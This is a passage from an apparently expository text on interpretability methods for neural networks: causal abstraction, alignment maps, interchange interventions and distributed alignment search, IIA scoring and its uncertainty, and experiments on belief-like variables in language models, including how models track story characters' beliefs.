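To show that the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network, Geiger, Harding and Icard pair each input of the circuit with the same input of the network. They pair B₁ with the group {h₁, h₂} and B₂ with {h₃, h₄}. Each of these variables is 1 if its two units are equal and 0 otherwise. They pair C with y, where C is 1 if y is 0 or less. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

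Suppose the input is (1, 0, 1, 1), so that the left pair differs and the right pair matches. The first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and y is 0.01, which translates to C = 0. Overwriting h₁ and h₂ with 0 changes y to 0, which translates to C = 1. In the circuit, the same intervention sets B₁ to 1. B₂ is already 1, so C becomes 1 and the two models agree. They also agree for every other setting of B₁ and B₂, because the rest of the network depends only on a and b, and the table covers all four combinations.

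The activation patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) both realise "the left pair differs" and have the same effect on the output, so B₁ does not have the problem that total cholesterol has.

The map as stated would assign B₁ = 1 to the pattern (1, 1), because the two units are equal. But this pattern would make a = 2, so if the right pair matches, y would be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02. That translates to C = 0, whereas the circuit gives C = 1. This mismatch does not count against the abstraction, because no input can make both h₁ and h₂ positive. Geiger and colleagues explain in a footnote that constructive abstraction concerns only interventions within the range of what actually happens in the network on its inputs, so the match between the circuit and the network need not hold outside that range.

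Pairing B₁ with {h₁, h₃} instead would fail. Both units are 0 for the input (0, 0, 0, 0), where the left pair matches and B₁ = 1, and for (0, 1, 0, 0), where the left pair differs and B₁ = 0. No map can assign both values of B₁ to the same activations.

### How abstraction differs from prediction and probing

A model can predict all of a network's answers without being an abstraction of how the network reaches them. For example, another algorithm for the same task compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, then checks whether the two results agree. It gives the same answer as the XNOR circuit for all 16 inputs, because both return true exactly when the number of ones is even.

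The network does not use this other algorithm. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) produce the same hidden activations, all 0. But x₁ and x₃ match in the first input and differ in the second, so nothing in the hidden layers can represent whether they match.

Abstraction also requires more than a successful probe. The map from {h₁, h₂} to B₁ is a kind of probe, since it reads off whether the left pair matches. Another probe on the same two units could identify without error which input of an unequal pair is larger, because their activations are (1, 0) when x₁ is larger and (0, 1) when x₂ is. But replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) leaves every later activation unchanged, so the network does not use this information.

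Geiger, Harding and Icard draw on three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The units h₁ and h₂ meet these conditions for the property of whether the left pair matches. They carry that information, and the output depends on it. They can also misrepresent it. If a researcher sets them to (1, 0) when the left pair matches, the network proceeds as if the pair differed and gives the wrong answer. A probe provides evidence only for the first condition.

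### Trained networks and alignment maps

Training seldom produces such tidy groups of units, because backpropagation does not require each unit to serve only one purpose. In earlier work, Geiger and his collaborators trained a network on the pair-matching task and looked for groups of units that could play the roles of B₁ and B₂, but found none.

Constructive abstraction cannot separate two variables that share all their units, because each unit can belong to only one group. A researcher could put the shared units into one group, but the high-level model would then have one variable instead of two.

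The solution is to re-describe the activations before grouping them. In the network whose two units had the activations u = H + T and v = H − T, an alignment map can recover the beliefs:

(u, v) → ((u + v)/2, (u − v)/2) = (H, T)

The map is invertible, so it loses no information. After applying it, a researcher can match one coordinate to the belief about the hotel and the other to the belief about the train. To remove only the belief about the hotel from a network that holds both, the researcher converts the activations (2, 0) to (1, 1), sets the hotel coordinate H to 0 to get (0, 1), and reverses the map to get (1, −1).

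*Causal Abstraction* gives a similar example with a rotation. Two units store a pair of binary inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees, and an output unit computes whether both inputs are 1. The inputs (1, 1) produce activations of about (1.28, 0.60), while (0, 1) produces about (0.34, 0.94), so changing one input changes both units. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives each input its own coordinate.

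Geiger, Harding and Icard call the resulting relation abstraction-under-translation, using "translation" to mean an alignment map. A high-level model stands in this relation to a network if some alignment map from an allowed class re-describes the network so that the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of it. Allowing a larger class of maps makes the definition easier to satisfy. For the network trained on the pair-matching task, rotating the activations of a hidden layer was enough to reveal the XNOR circuit. The researchers used distributed alignment search to learn the rotation from examples.

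Interventions become more complicated after such a re-description. Setting H to 0 changes the rule for the first unit from u = H + T to u = T, and the rule for the second from v = H − T to v = −T, so both units still depend on whether the network has the belief about the train.

Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover changes of this kind, which they call interventionals. They require the interventionals a researcher uses to share two properties with ordinary interventions. The order of setting two different variables must not matter, and if someone sets the same variable twice, the second setting must replace the first. These properties let a researcher manipulate H and T separately, even though the beliefs share units.

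### Approximate abstraction

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, and a single wrong prediction is enough for it to fail. Approximate abstraction allows the two sides of the equation to differ and measures by how much. In the version given in *Causal Abstraction*, a researcher has to choose three things:

- a measure of how similar the translated result from the network is to the result from the high-level model
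- a probability for each intervention, which determines how much it counts
- a way to summarise the results in one number, such as the average

Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score in experiments on neural networks, is an average. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use the largest discrepancy instead, so one serious failure counts even if it is rare.

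A score means little unless one knows which interventions the researcher tested. In the network with the misprinted weights, which has +0.99 in the last two places, the output is 0 only when both pairs match. The XNOR circuit therefore predicts the answer correctly in three of the four rows of the table, failing only when both pairs differ. Its score is 75% if all four combinations are equally likely, 100% if the researcher never tests a case in which both pairs differ, and zero if it is judged by its worst case.

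Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern also prove that, for constructive maps, a model that is approximately right about a network is exactly right about some altered version of it. Here the altered network could have −0.99 in place of +0.99. The size of the alteration shows how far the high-level model is from describing the real network.

The misprinted network also has an exact abstraction, in which C is 1 only if B₁ and B₂ are both 1. However, an exact model is not always clearly preferable to an approximate one. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that almost always follows the XNOR circuit, except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as if they were the same. A more complicated model could include this exception and match the network perfectly, but the exception would then be part of the algorithm. Only the simpler model lets us say that the network misrepresents the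 two objects as the same, and that this explains its wrong answer.

An imperfect score therefore has at least two explanations. The network may lack the variable that the researcher proposed, or it may have the variable and sometimes give it the wrong value. To decide between them, the researcher has to look at which interventions failed. Failures confined to a few inputs that the network also gets wrong without intervention suggest that it has the variable but sometimes makes mistakes. If the failures are spread across many inputs that the network normally gets right, they suggest that the high-level model, or its pairing with the network, is wrong.

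## Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

To score a high-level model against a real network, researchers need a standard way of intervening on both. The usual one is the interchange intervention, in which they save some of the activations the network has on one input and insert them while it processes another. A single swap takes five steps:

1. Choose a base input, a source input and a high-level variable, along with the part of the network that supposedly carries that variable.
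2. Run the network on the source input and store the activations of that part.
3. Run the network on the base input, overwriting the part with the stored activations when the computation reaches it. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Do the same in the high-level model: give it the base input, but fix the variable at the value it has under the source input.
5. Compare the two outputs.

In the butler example, suppose the system has heard in the base input that the hotel is closed and the train is cancelled, so H = T = 1. In the source input it has heard neither, so H = T = 0. Suppose also that we know which activations carry H, and we copy only those from the source run into the base run. The network now processes the case as if H = 0 and T = 1. Its verdict changes to 0 if it follows the rule L = H, and stays at 1 if it follows L = T. The swap therefore distinguishes two rules that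 agree on both inputs that ever occur.

That swap doesn't rule out "H and T", which also predicts 0. Swapping T alone does, because L = H then predicts 1 and "H and T" predicts 0. (Under "H or T", neither swap changes the verdict.)

Many papers call this procedure activation patching, although that term also covers overwriting activations with zeros or random noise. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for preferring values from a second input, which is that each part then only takes values it would have on some real input. The inserted and remaining activations may still form a combination that no input produces.

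### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model agree:

IIA = (swaps after which the outputs match) / (swaps tested)

For a small network, researchers can test every ordered pair of inputs. For a language model they test a sample.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe a network that answers every input correctly but fails some swaps. It receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. The high-level model has the variables V₁ = x₁ and V₂ = x₂ and answers "true" if both are 1, so it has the same form as the rule "H and T". The network computes:

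h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂
y = h₁ + h₂ − 1

It answers "true" if y is above 0. The input (1, 1) gives a y of 0.05, and the other three inputs give −0.45 or lower, so all four answers are right.

We now pair V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. The four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and swapping either variable in each pair gives 32 swaps. In one of these, the base is (1, 1), the source is (1, 0), and we swap h₁. Since x₁ is 1 in both inputs, V₁ does not change and the high-level model still predicts "true". But h₁ also depends slightly on x₂, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.45, which lowers y from 0.05 to 0, and the network outputs "false".

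Six of the 32 swaps fail, so the score is 26/32, or 81.25%. This overstates how well the network matches the high-level model. The high-level model predicts "false" after 24 of the swaps, and the network's output matches every time. The high-level model predicts "true" after the other eight, and the network's output matches only twice. In both of those cases the base and the source are the same input, (1, 1), so the swap changes nothing. A network that always output "false" would have scored 75%.

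Geiger and colleagues use this network to introduce interchange intervention training, which adjusts a network's weights until swaps have the effects that the high-level model predicts. A single update raised the score from 81.25% to 100%. This method builds a network with a known structure, but a researcher who wants to find out how an existing network works has to leave its weights alone and look for a better pairing.

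### How distributed alignment search works

Trying every possible pairing soon becomes impractical. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units from a layer of 32. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimate that testing them all would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. The search would also miss a variable spread across units that carry other information. They therefore introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the high-level model's predictions to learn an alignment map from examples. DAS took 502 seconds on the same problem.

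The map is an orthogonal matrix, R, which rotates the space of activations and may also reflect it, but does not stretch it. After the rotation, the researcher assigns the first k coordinates to a high-level variable. Let h_base and h_source be the vectors of the chosen layer under the two inputs, and let P be the projection that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to 0. The layer's vector after the swap is:

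h_new = R⁻¹[(I − P)R h_base + P R h_source]

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so I − P keeps the coordinates that P removes. DAS rotates both vectors, takes the first k coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back.

In the network whose two units had activations H + T and H − T, suitable directions are (1, 1)/√2 for H and (1, −1)/√2 for T. Rotating into these directions takes the base vector (2, 0) to about (1.41, 1.41), while the source vector stays at (0, 0). Replacing the base's H coordinate with the source's gives (0, 1.41). Rotating back gives (1, −1), the activations when only the belief about the train is present.

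To find R, DAS starts from an arbitrary orthogonal matrix and tries it on many pairs of inputs. For each pair, the high-level model supplies the answer the network should give after the swap. DAS adds up the following loss and changes R by gradient descent to reduce it:

loss = −Σ log(probability the network gives to the predicted answer after the swap)

That swap adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network gives the predicted answer a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

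Only R changes during this process. The network's weights and the high-level model stay frozen, so DAS cannot train the network to implement the algorithm being tested. The researcher still has to choose the layer, the position in the text and the number of coordinates, k, and usually repeats the search for several choices.

Because DAS chooses R to make the high-level model's predictions come true, a high score on the pairs used for learning is weak evidence. Researchers should score the result on pairs not used in the search. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) use three separate sets of pairs: one to fit the pairing, one to choose its settings and one for the final test. They add that a high score on the test pairs supports the pairing for that set, but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction.

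Testing on new pairs doesn't help if they share a flaw with the old ones. Suppose a network follows L = T, but H and T are equal in every available input. A researcher who believes the rule is L = H uses DAS to look for H. After each swap, L = H predicts the verdict that belongs to the source input. DAS can produce that verdict by finding the direction that carries T, or the verdict itself. It would score 100% on both old and new pairs, and the researcher would mistake the belief about the train for the belief about the hotel. To find the activations that carry H, the researcher needs inputs in which H and T differ, or other questions whose answers depend on the hotel but not the train.

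### Three algorithms for the same task

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on the pair-matching task, this time using random vectors as the objects to compare. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 1.92 million examples, after which it was always right, even about objects it had never seen. They then compared three high-level models, all of which also solve the task perfectly:

- one computes whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches
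- one computes only whether the left pair matches, and leaves the rest to the final step
- one only records which object came first, and leaves everything else to the final step

The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 units in each layer, when DAS assigned eight coordinates to each variable. Half of the correct answers were "true", so guessing would score about 50%.

| High-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
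|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs compared | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Left pair compared | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| First object recorded | 52% | 53% | 51% |

These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps that DAS learned from, so they may be somewhat too high. The difference between 100% and 52% is still large, and it distinguishes algorithms that have identical input-output behaviour. The drop after the first layer is consistent with the network having already begun to combine the two comparisons into its answer.

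The rotation was essential. Without it, the best block of neighbouring units in the first layer scored only 60% for the model that compares both pairs. The number of coordinates mattered less. DAS scored 88% with one coordinate for each comparison and 97% with two.

The 90% score for the left pair alone is a little odd, because swapping the left-pair coordinates from the successful alignment should have satisfied this simpler model almost perfectly. DAS presumably found a poor rotation in those runs, so a score below 100% may result from a failed search rather than an incorrect high-level model.

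The researchers then tested whether the coordinates for "the left pair matches" represented that relation or stored the objects so that a later layer could compare them. They froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside those coordinates to look for the identity of the first object. The second rotation scored 51%, so the network appears to have kept the relation without the objects.

The same check came out differently for BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from "A man is talking to someone in a taxi", because a taxi is a car. In BERT's ninth layer, DAS found coordinates that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails the other, with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation picked out the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT was storing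 the two words, and the coordinates acted like a judgement about those words only when the coordinates were swapped together. Similarly, a variable that seems to stand for "the butler's story is impossible" might turn out to hold separate information about the hotel and the train.

As a further check, Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, which answered at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it did better when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because there was much more random structure to search. A high IIA is therefore weaker evidence when the layer is very wide relative to the task.

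### Larger models and a common benchmark

Choosing k is harder in large models, where each trial takes a lot of computation. Boundless DAS removes this choice by learning soft boundaries that determine how many coordinates each variable gets (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Bucketing the Good Apples*). Wu and colleagues introduced it in 2023 in *Interpretability at Scale* and tested it on Alpaca, a language model with about seven billion weights. They gave Alpaca a price and two limits, and asked it to say "yes" only if the price lay between them. The high-level model that fitted well had two true-or-false variables, which recorded whether the price was above the lower limit and whether it was below the upper limit. Alpaca is long out of date, but the experiment extended the method from small networks to a general-purpose language model.

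By 2025 researchers had several rival methods for finding variables, and Mueller and colleagues built the MIB benchmark to compare them on the same tasks. In one task, a model answers multiple-choice questions. The proposed high-level model finds the position of the correct choice, then looks up the letter at that position. To separate these two variables, the researchers used source inputs that differ from the base input in both. Suppose the correct choice is third in the base input, where the letters are A, B, C and D, and first in the source input, where they are W, X, Y and Z. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer A, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer W.

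Another task is addition. A model that adds the way children learn at school carries a one from the units column for 17 + 25 and carries nothing for 30 + 47. If a researcher replaces the carried digit in the first sum with the one from the second, the answer should change from 42 to 32. A third task concerns facts about cities, such as which country a city is in.

The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights. Each cell contains the average IIA over the model's layers, with the best layer in brackets.

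| Method | Position of the answer | Carried digit | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% (91%) | 54% (65%) | 58% (64%) |
| Selected units | 66% (73%) | 47% (58%) | 53% (59%) |
| Selected principal components | 53% (74%) | 37% (56%) | 48% (54%) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58% (65%) | 38% (55%) | 50% (57%) |
| Whole vector | 46% (68%) | 35% (45%) | 47% (53%) |

Principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most. The autoencoder features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to represent activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Neither method uses the high-level model to create its directions, although a later step uses it to select among them. DAS creates its directions to match the high-level model, so Mueller and colleagues were not surprised that it did best. Across the tasks and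 models scored by IIA, DAS had the highest average in every case but one. The autoencoder features were no better than ordinary units.

The exception was the carried digit in Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model, where DAS averaged 31% and selecting single units averaged 33%. Mueller and colleagues considered these scores no better than chance, and saw only faint signs of success in Llama. They suggest that the models may have no variable for the carried digit, or may represent it non-linearly, so that a rotation cannot isolate it. These low scores show that DAS does not produce a high score for every plausible hypothesis.

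DAS still has to search each candidate location separately. Chang and colleagues' method, PLOT, first compares how swaps at many locations affect the output and matches these effects to those of the high-level variables. Using PLOT to choose where to run DAS made the search about 20 times faster on the multiple-choice task, with similar accuracy.

### What a partial score can mean

Most scores for language models lie well below 100%. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a high-level model that succeeds in 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. The average doesn't settle this, because the network might follow the high-level model closely on 70% of inputs and do something else on the rest, or it might follow a different algorithm throughout that often happens to give the same result.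 Ordinary mistakes by the network are a less likely explanation for a score below 100% when researchers test only inputs that it answers correctly, as in MIB.

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They used DAS to look for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair, and the total. In the first four layers they could find each number separately, and by layer 11 they could find only the total. In the layers between, every candidate except the total had an intermediate score. They attribute this to the network being further along with the addition for some inputs than for others at the same layer.

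They therefore combined several high-level models into one that treats different inputs differently. For example, the combined model might start by adding the first two numbers when the first number is small, and the last two when it is larger. Inputs that fit none of the specific models go to a trivial model whose only intermediate variable is the final answer. The trivial model is always right because it includes no steps before that answer, so a score has to be read alongside the share of inputs that the specific models cover. In a task with 64 logical expressions, no single model they compared covered more than about half of the inputs without a failed swap, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

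Some of this gain comes from selection, because Pîslar and colleagues assigned inputs to models after seeing which swaps had succeeded, and counted only swaps between inputs assigned to the same model. The approach is still useful for the question about Clouseau. A combined model could describe a network as relying on the hotel for some inputs and on the train for others, which is closer to a description of what the network did on one occasion than an average over all inputs is.

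The method in *Bucketing the Good Apples* includes a check on such selection. Li and colleagues connect two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. They also train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group. If it succeeds, the group's boundary is probably not an accident of the sample.

Li and colleagues first tried this on a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each of the three conditions is true half the time. DAS found a place in the seventh layer that seemed to carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether o₁ and o₂ were both true. When they were not, the answer was o₃, which suggested that the activations carried o₃ rather than the answer. Activations that carried only o₃ would agree with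 the predictions for the final answer in 81% of random swaps, close to the observed 78%. Starting from a high-level model that contained only the answer, they recovered the whole formula by repeating the procedure.

In a second experiment, Gemma-2 2B was given ten short statements about who filled which container with what, followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer using the statement's position in the list. This held for the first three statements and the last one but failed for most of those in the middle, a pattern that an average score would have hidden.

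The third experiment shows that a high score within a group can also mislead. Li and colleagues used a variant of DAS to find where Llama-3.1 8B represents the language spoken in a city. The IIA was only 14.3% on new pairs, but about 98% within groups made up mainly of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so success there is easy. As in the network that scored 81.25%, the informative swaps are the ones that should change the answer. Here, those are swaps between cities with different languages, and they mostly failed.

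### How certain a score is

An IIA from a sample of swaps is an estimate, and another sample would give a slightly different number. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets out how to attach a margin of error to such scores. If a researcher decides in advance to test n randomly chosen swaps, then with a probability of at least 95% the true score lies within this distance of the measured one:

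margin = √(ln(40) / 2n)

With 1,000 swaps, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points, so a measured 90% is compatible with a true value from about 86% to 94%. Reducing the margin to one point requires more than 18,000 swaps.

This formula no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. One version adapts to how much the results vary, and needs far fewer tests when nearly all of them succeed. In an experiment with a compressed network for recognising handwritten digits, this version needed 64 tests to establish that the network matched the original in at least 90% of swaps, while a simpler version needed 1,141.

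Choosing the best result from many attempts also inflates a score. If a researcher runs DAS on 20 layers and reports the highest IIA, that score may be high partly by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted probability of error by 20, which widens each confidence interval. Another is to score the chosen layer on new pairs, which removes the inflation.

A margin of error applies only to the kind of swap that the researcher sampled. Asiaee compared the digit network with a version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, swapping each of the remaining units with a fixed probability. The two networks agreed in 99% of tests when that probability was 10%, but in only 69% when it was 50%. Because agreement depended on the swap probability, Asiaee advises researchers to state how they chose their interventions and to report results for both weak and strong ones.

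## Belief-like variables and experiments that swap them

A high interchange intervention accuracy is evidence that part of a network behaves like a variable in a high-level model. Calling that variable a belief requires further justification. In the butler example, the coordinate labelled H might record that the system takes the hotel to be closed, or only that the text contains a sentence saying so. If the system has reason to believe every such sentence it reads, swaps will have the same effects in both cases.

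### Conditions for representation and belief

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Two hidden units in the pair-matching network met all three conditions.

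Philosophers disagree about whether the last condition is needed. Harding includes it, arguing that representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation should explain why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither explains anything on its own, so a test for representation can leave out misrepresentation. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein consider the condition redundant for beliefs, because anything that can mark a claim as true can also mark a false claim as true.

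Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside a language model because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work well on models. One can test whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q by offering a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. A language model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. They ask instead whether the model has an internal representation of truth, meaning some way of tagging claims as true or false that helps determine its output. They set four conditions for such a representation to be belief-like, and a model can satisfy each to a greater or lesser degree.

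*Accuracy* requires the tags to be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. But accuracy on one set of sentences is not enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes were evidently detecting something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

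*Coherence* requires the tags to be consistent. A model that tags "Paris is in France" as true should tag "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should not change its tag. The tags should also extend to combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". But properties other than truth can also be coherent, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's example "most Westerners believe this", which would pass many of the same checks as "this is true".

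*Uniformity* requires the model to mark truth in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, since its purpose is to let researchers read beliefs in areas where they don't already know the answers. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence that models don't meet it, since the direction marking truth could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

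*Use* requires the tags to affect the output in the way beliefs should. Suppose someone tells a model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation as a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also persist over time. This matters less for the question about Clouseau, which concerns only the beliefs active when he judged the butler.

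### Which conditions a swap tests

An ordinary interchange intervention bears directly on only some of these conditions:

| Condition | What the swap shows | What else to test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | the part differs between the two inputs in a way that affects the output | whether a probe can read the property on new inputs |
| Use | whether the output changes as the high-level model predicts | other tasks that should depend on the same belief |
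| Misrepresentation | whether the network proceeds as if a wrong value were right | whether wrong values also explain the network's ordinary mistakes |
| Accuracy | nothing | whether the values match the facts on settled questions |
| Coherence | nothing | swaps with reworded and negated versions of a sentence |
| Uniformity | nothing, if all inputs concern one subject | the same alignment on other subjects |

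Even for use, the prediction depends on what else the high-level model includes. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs are as useful to a system that wants to deceive as to one that wants to tell the truth, though the two will say different things. If the butler had bribed Clouseau, Clouseau would call him honest whatever he believed about the hotel. Changing H would then not change the verdict, although Clouseau might still use H to decide which lies to tell.

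These four conditions also concern a general tag for truth, whereas H stands for one particular belief. A belief has a content, here that the hotel is closed, and involves an attitude, here taking that content to be true. If the base input reports that the hotel is closed and the source input doesn't mention the hotel, a swap may change both the content and the attitude. A better source would contain the same sentence and a good reason to reject it, such as that the witness was thinking of another hotel. If swapping from that source changes the verdict, the mere presence of the sentence cannot explain the change, because both inputs contain it.

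### Information that a network holds without apparently using it

It is often hard to know which information a network needs in natural language. For this reason, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. Each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The number of open brackets, or depth, after each symbol in this example is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

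Probes could read the depth from the networks' activations. In harder versions of the task, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the directions the probe had found did not reduce accuracy. The networks relied instead on attention between matching brackets. In the second of their two layers, almost all the attention at a closing bracket went to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that link reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link.

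When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that determine where attention goes, they found that the directions for depth and distance did help compute the link. The network may therefore use the depth information at one step and no longer need it at a later one. A researcher who looked for a belief only at the later step could wrongly conclude that the belief had played no part.

A similar experiment with addition produced a negative result that is harder to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied versions of Olmo-3 7B, an open language model, as they worked through sums step by step. Probes could recover the carried digits. Dalton then used a version of DAS to swap one carried digit between problems, choosing problems where the swap should change only one digit of the answer.

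On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the whole predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for a version trained on example answers, and in 12.5% for the final version, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. Replacing entire vectors at a chosen layer never worked. The models may not use the carried digit that the probes detected, but Dalton also considers it possible that they spread the computation over many places, represent the digit non-linearly, or add by a different method. The search may also have failed or looked in the wrong place.

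### How a language model tracks characters' beliefs

Some of the most detailed swaps of belief-like variables concern the beliefs of people in stories. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container, such as this one:

*Bob fills a bottle with beer. Then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does.*

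A model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains. The containers are opaque, and the prompt explains that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe.

The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model with 70 billion weights. Prakash and colleagues proposed that it answers the question about Carla in four steps:

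1. It gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which records whether that item came first or second in the story.
2. At the word "coffee", it brings together the IDs of Carla, the cup and the drink, all of which are "second".
3. When it reaches the question, it copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the end of the prompt. Attention matches these copies with the ones stored at "coffee" and retrieves the ID of the drink, "second".
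4. It uses that ID to find the second drink and retrieve the word itself, "coffee".

Each retrieval is called a lookback. Attention uses the copy at the end of the prompt as a pointer to find a matching copy earlier in the text and retrieve the information stored beside it.

To test the last step, they used a second story that reversed the order of the characters and containers and changed the drinks. There, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They then copied the vector at the end of the second prompt into the same place in the first. If the vector carried the answer, the model should now output "tea". If it carried only the ID "first", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which is wrong for both prompts.

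Swaps between layers 34 and 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer", while swaps after layer 56 changed it to "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to hold the drink's position first and then use it to retrieve the drink. The answer "beer" rules out the possibility that the swap merely moved a finished answer from one prompt to the other.

Other swaps supported the earlier steps:

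| Vectors replaced | Layers with the predicted effect | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| those of the characters and containers, with the drinks' vectors held fixed | 20–34 | these words carry their own IDs |
| those of both drinks | 33–38 | each drink's vector also holds the IDs of its character and container |
| the last one in the prompt | 34–52 | it holds the ID of the correct drink |
| the last one in the prompt | after 56 | it holds the drink itself |

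Prakash and colleagues then added sentences about who could see whom. If Bob can see Carla, he should know that the cup contains coffee. Swapping in the vectors of a sentence saying that Bob can see Carla changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. Swapping the vectors of the question and answer had the same effect only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither swap worked alone, but swapping both sets of vectors together did.

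Their explanation is that the model had by then made two matching copies of the information about visibility, so replacing only one left them mismatched. Someone who tested only one location at these layers would have concluded that the model did not use the information there. This is another possible reason for a negative result like Dalton's.

The evidence for the lookback mechanism is strong within these stories, but the stories are very simple. Each experiment used 80 cases, all of which the model answered correctly, and each story had only two characters. These choices could make the account look more general than it is. In Li and colleagues' test with ten similar statements, the hypothesis that a smaller model used position failed mostly in the middle of the list. A story with two sentences has no middle, so it could miss this kind of failure.

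The experiments also provide little evidence about whether the model could lose one character's belief while keeping the other's, as functional discreteness requires. This is plausible because the records for Bob and Carla are stored at different words, but Prakash and colleagues did not test it, since they exchanged the vectors of both drinks at once.

### A character's belief and the model's own

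The variables in these experiments represent what a character believes. The model can correctly answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains, even though the story describes the cup as containing coffee. Psychologists use this difference between belief and fact to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally misses an event that Anne sees, and the child has to track Sally's false belief as well as the facts.

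The conditions for belief therefore apply differently to beliefs that a model ascribes to others. A variable for what Bob believes should match the evidence available to Bob, and it should differ from the truth when Bob is mistaken. A model that represented Bob's beliefs perfectly could fail Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition if a researcher applied it to this variable.

Swaps can also be misleading if one confuses the model's own beliefs with those it attributes to others. Suppose a language model reads about Clouseau and predicts that he will call the butler a liar. A swap might show that the prediction depended on a variable for Clouseau's belief about the hotel and not on one for his belief about the train. That would show how the model explains Clouseau, but not which of its own beliefs it would use if asked to judge the butler.

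One can separate a character's belief from the facts of the story by asking about both. After a swap that is supposed to change only what Carla believes, the model should change its answer to "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" but not to "What does the cup contain?" In the simplest stories, a character's belief is just what that character put in the container, so a model could answer correctly by remembering who put what in which container. In stories where one character observes another, the model also has to work out which events each character knows about.

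### Answering from the prompt or from stored knowledge

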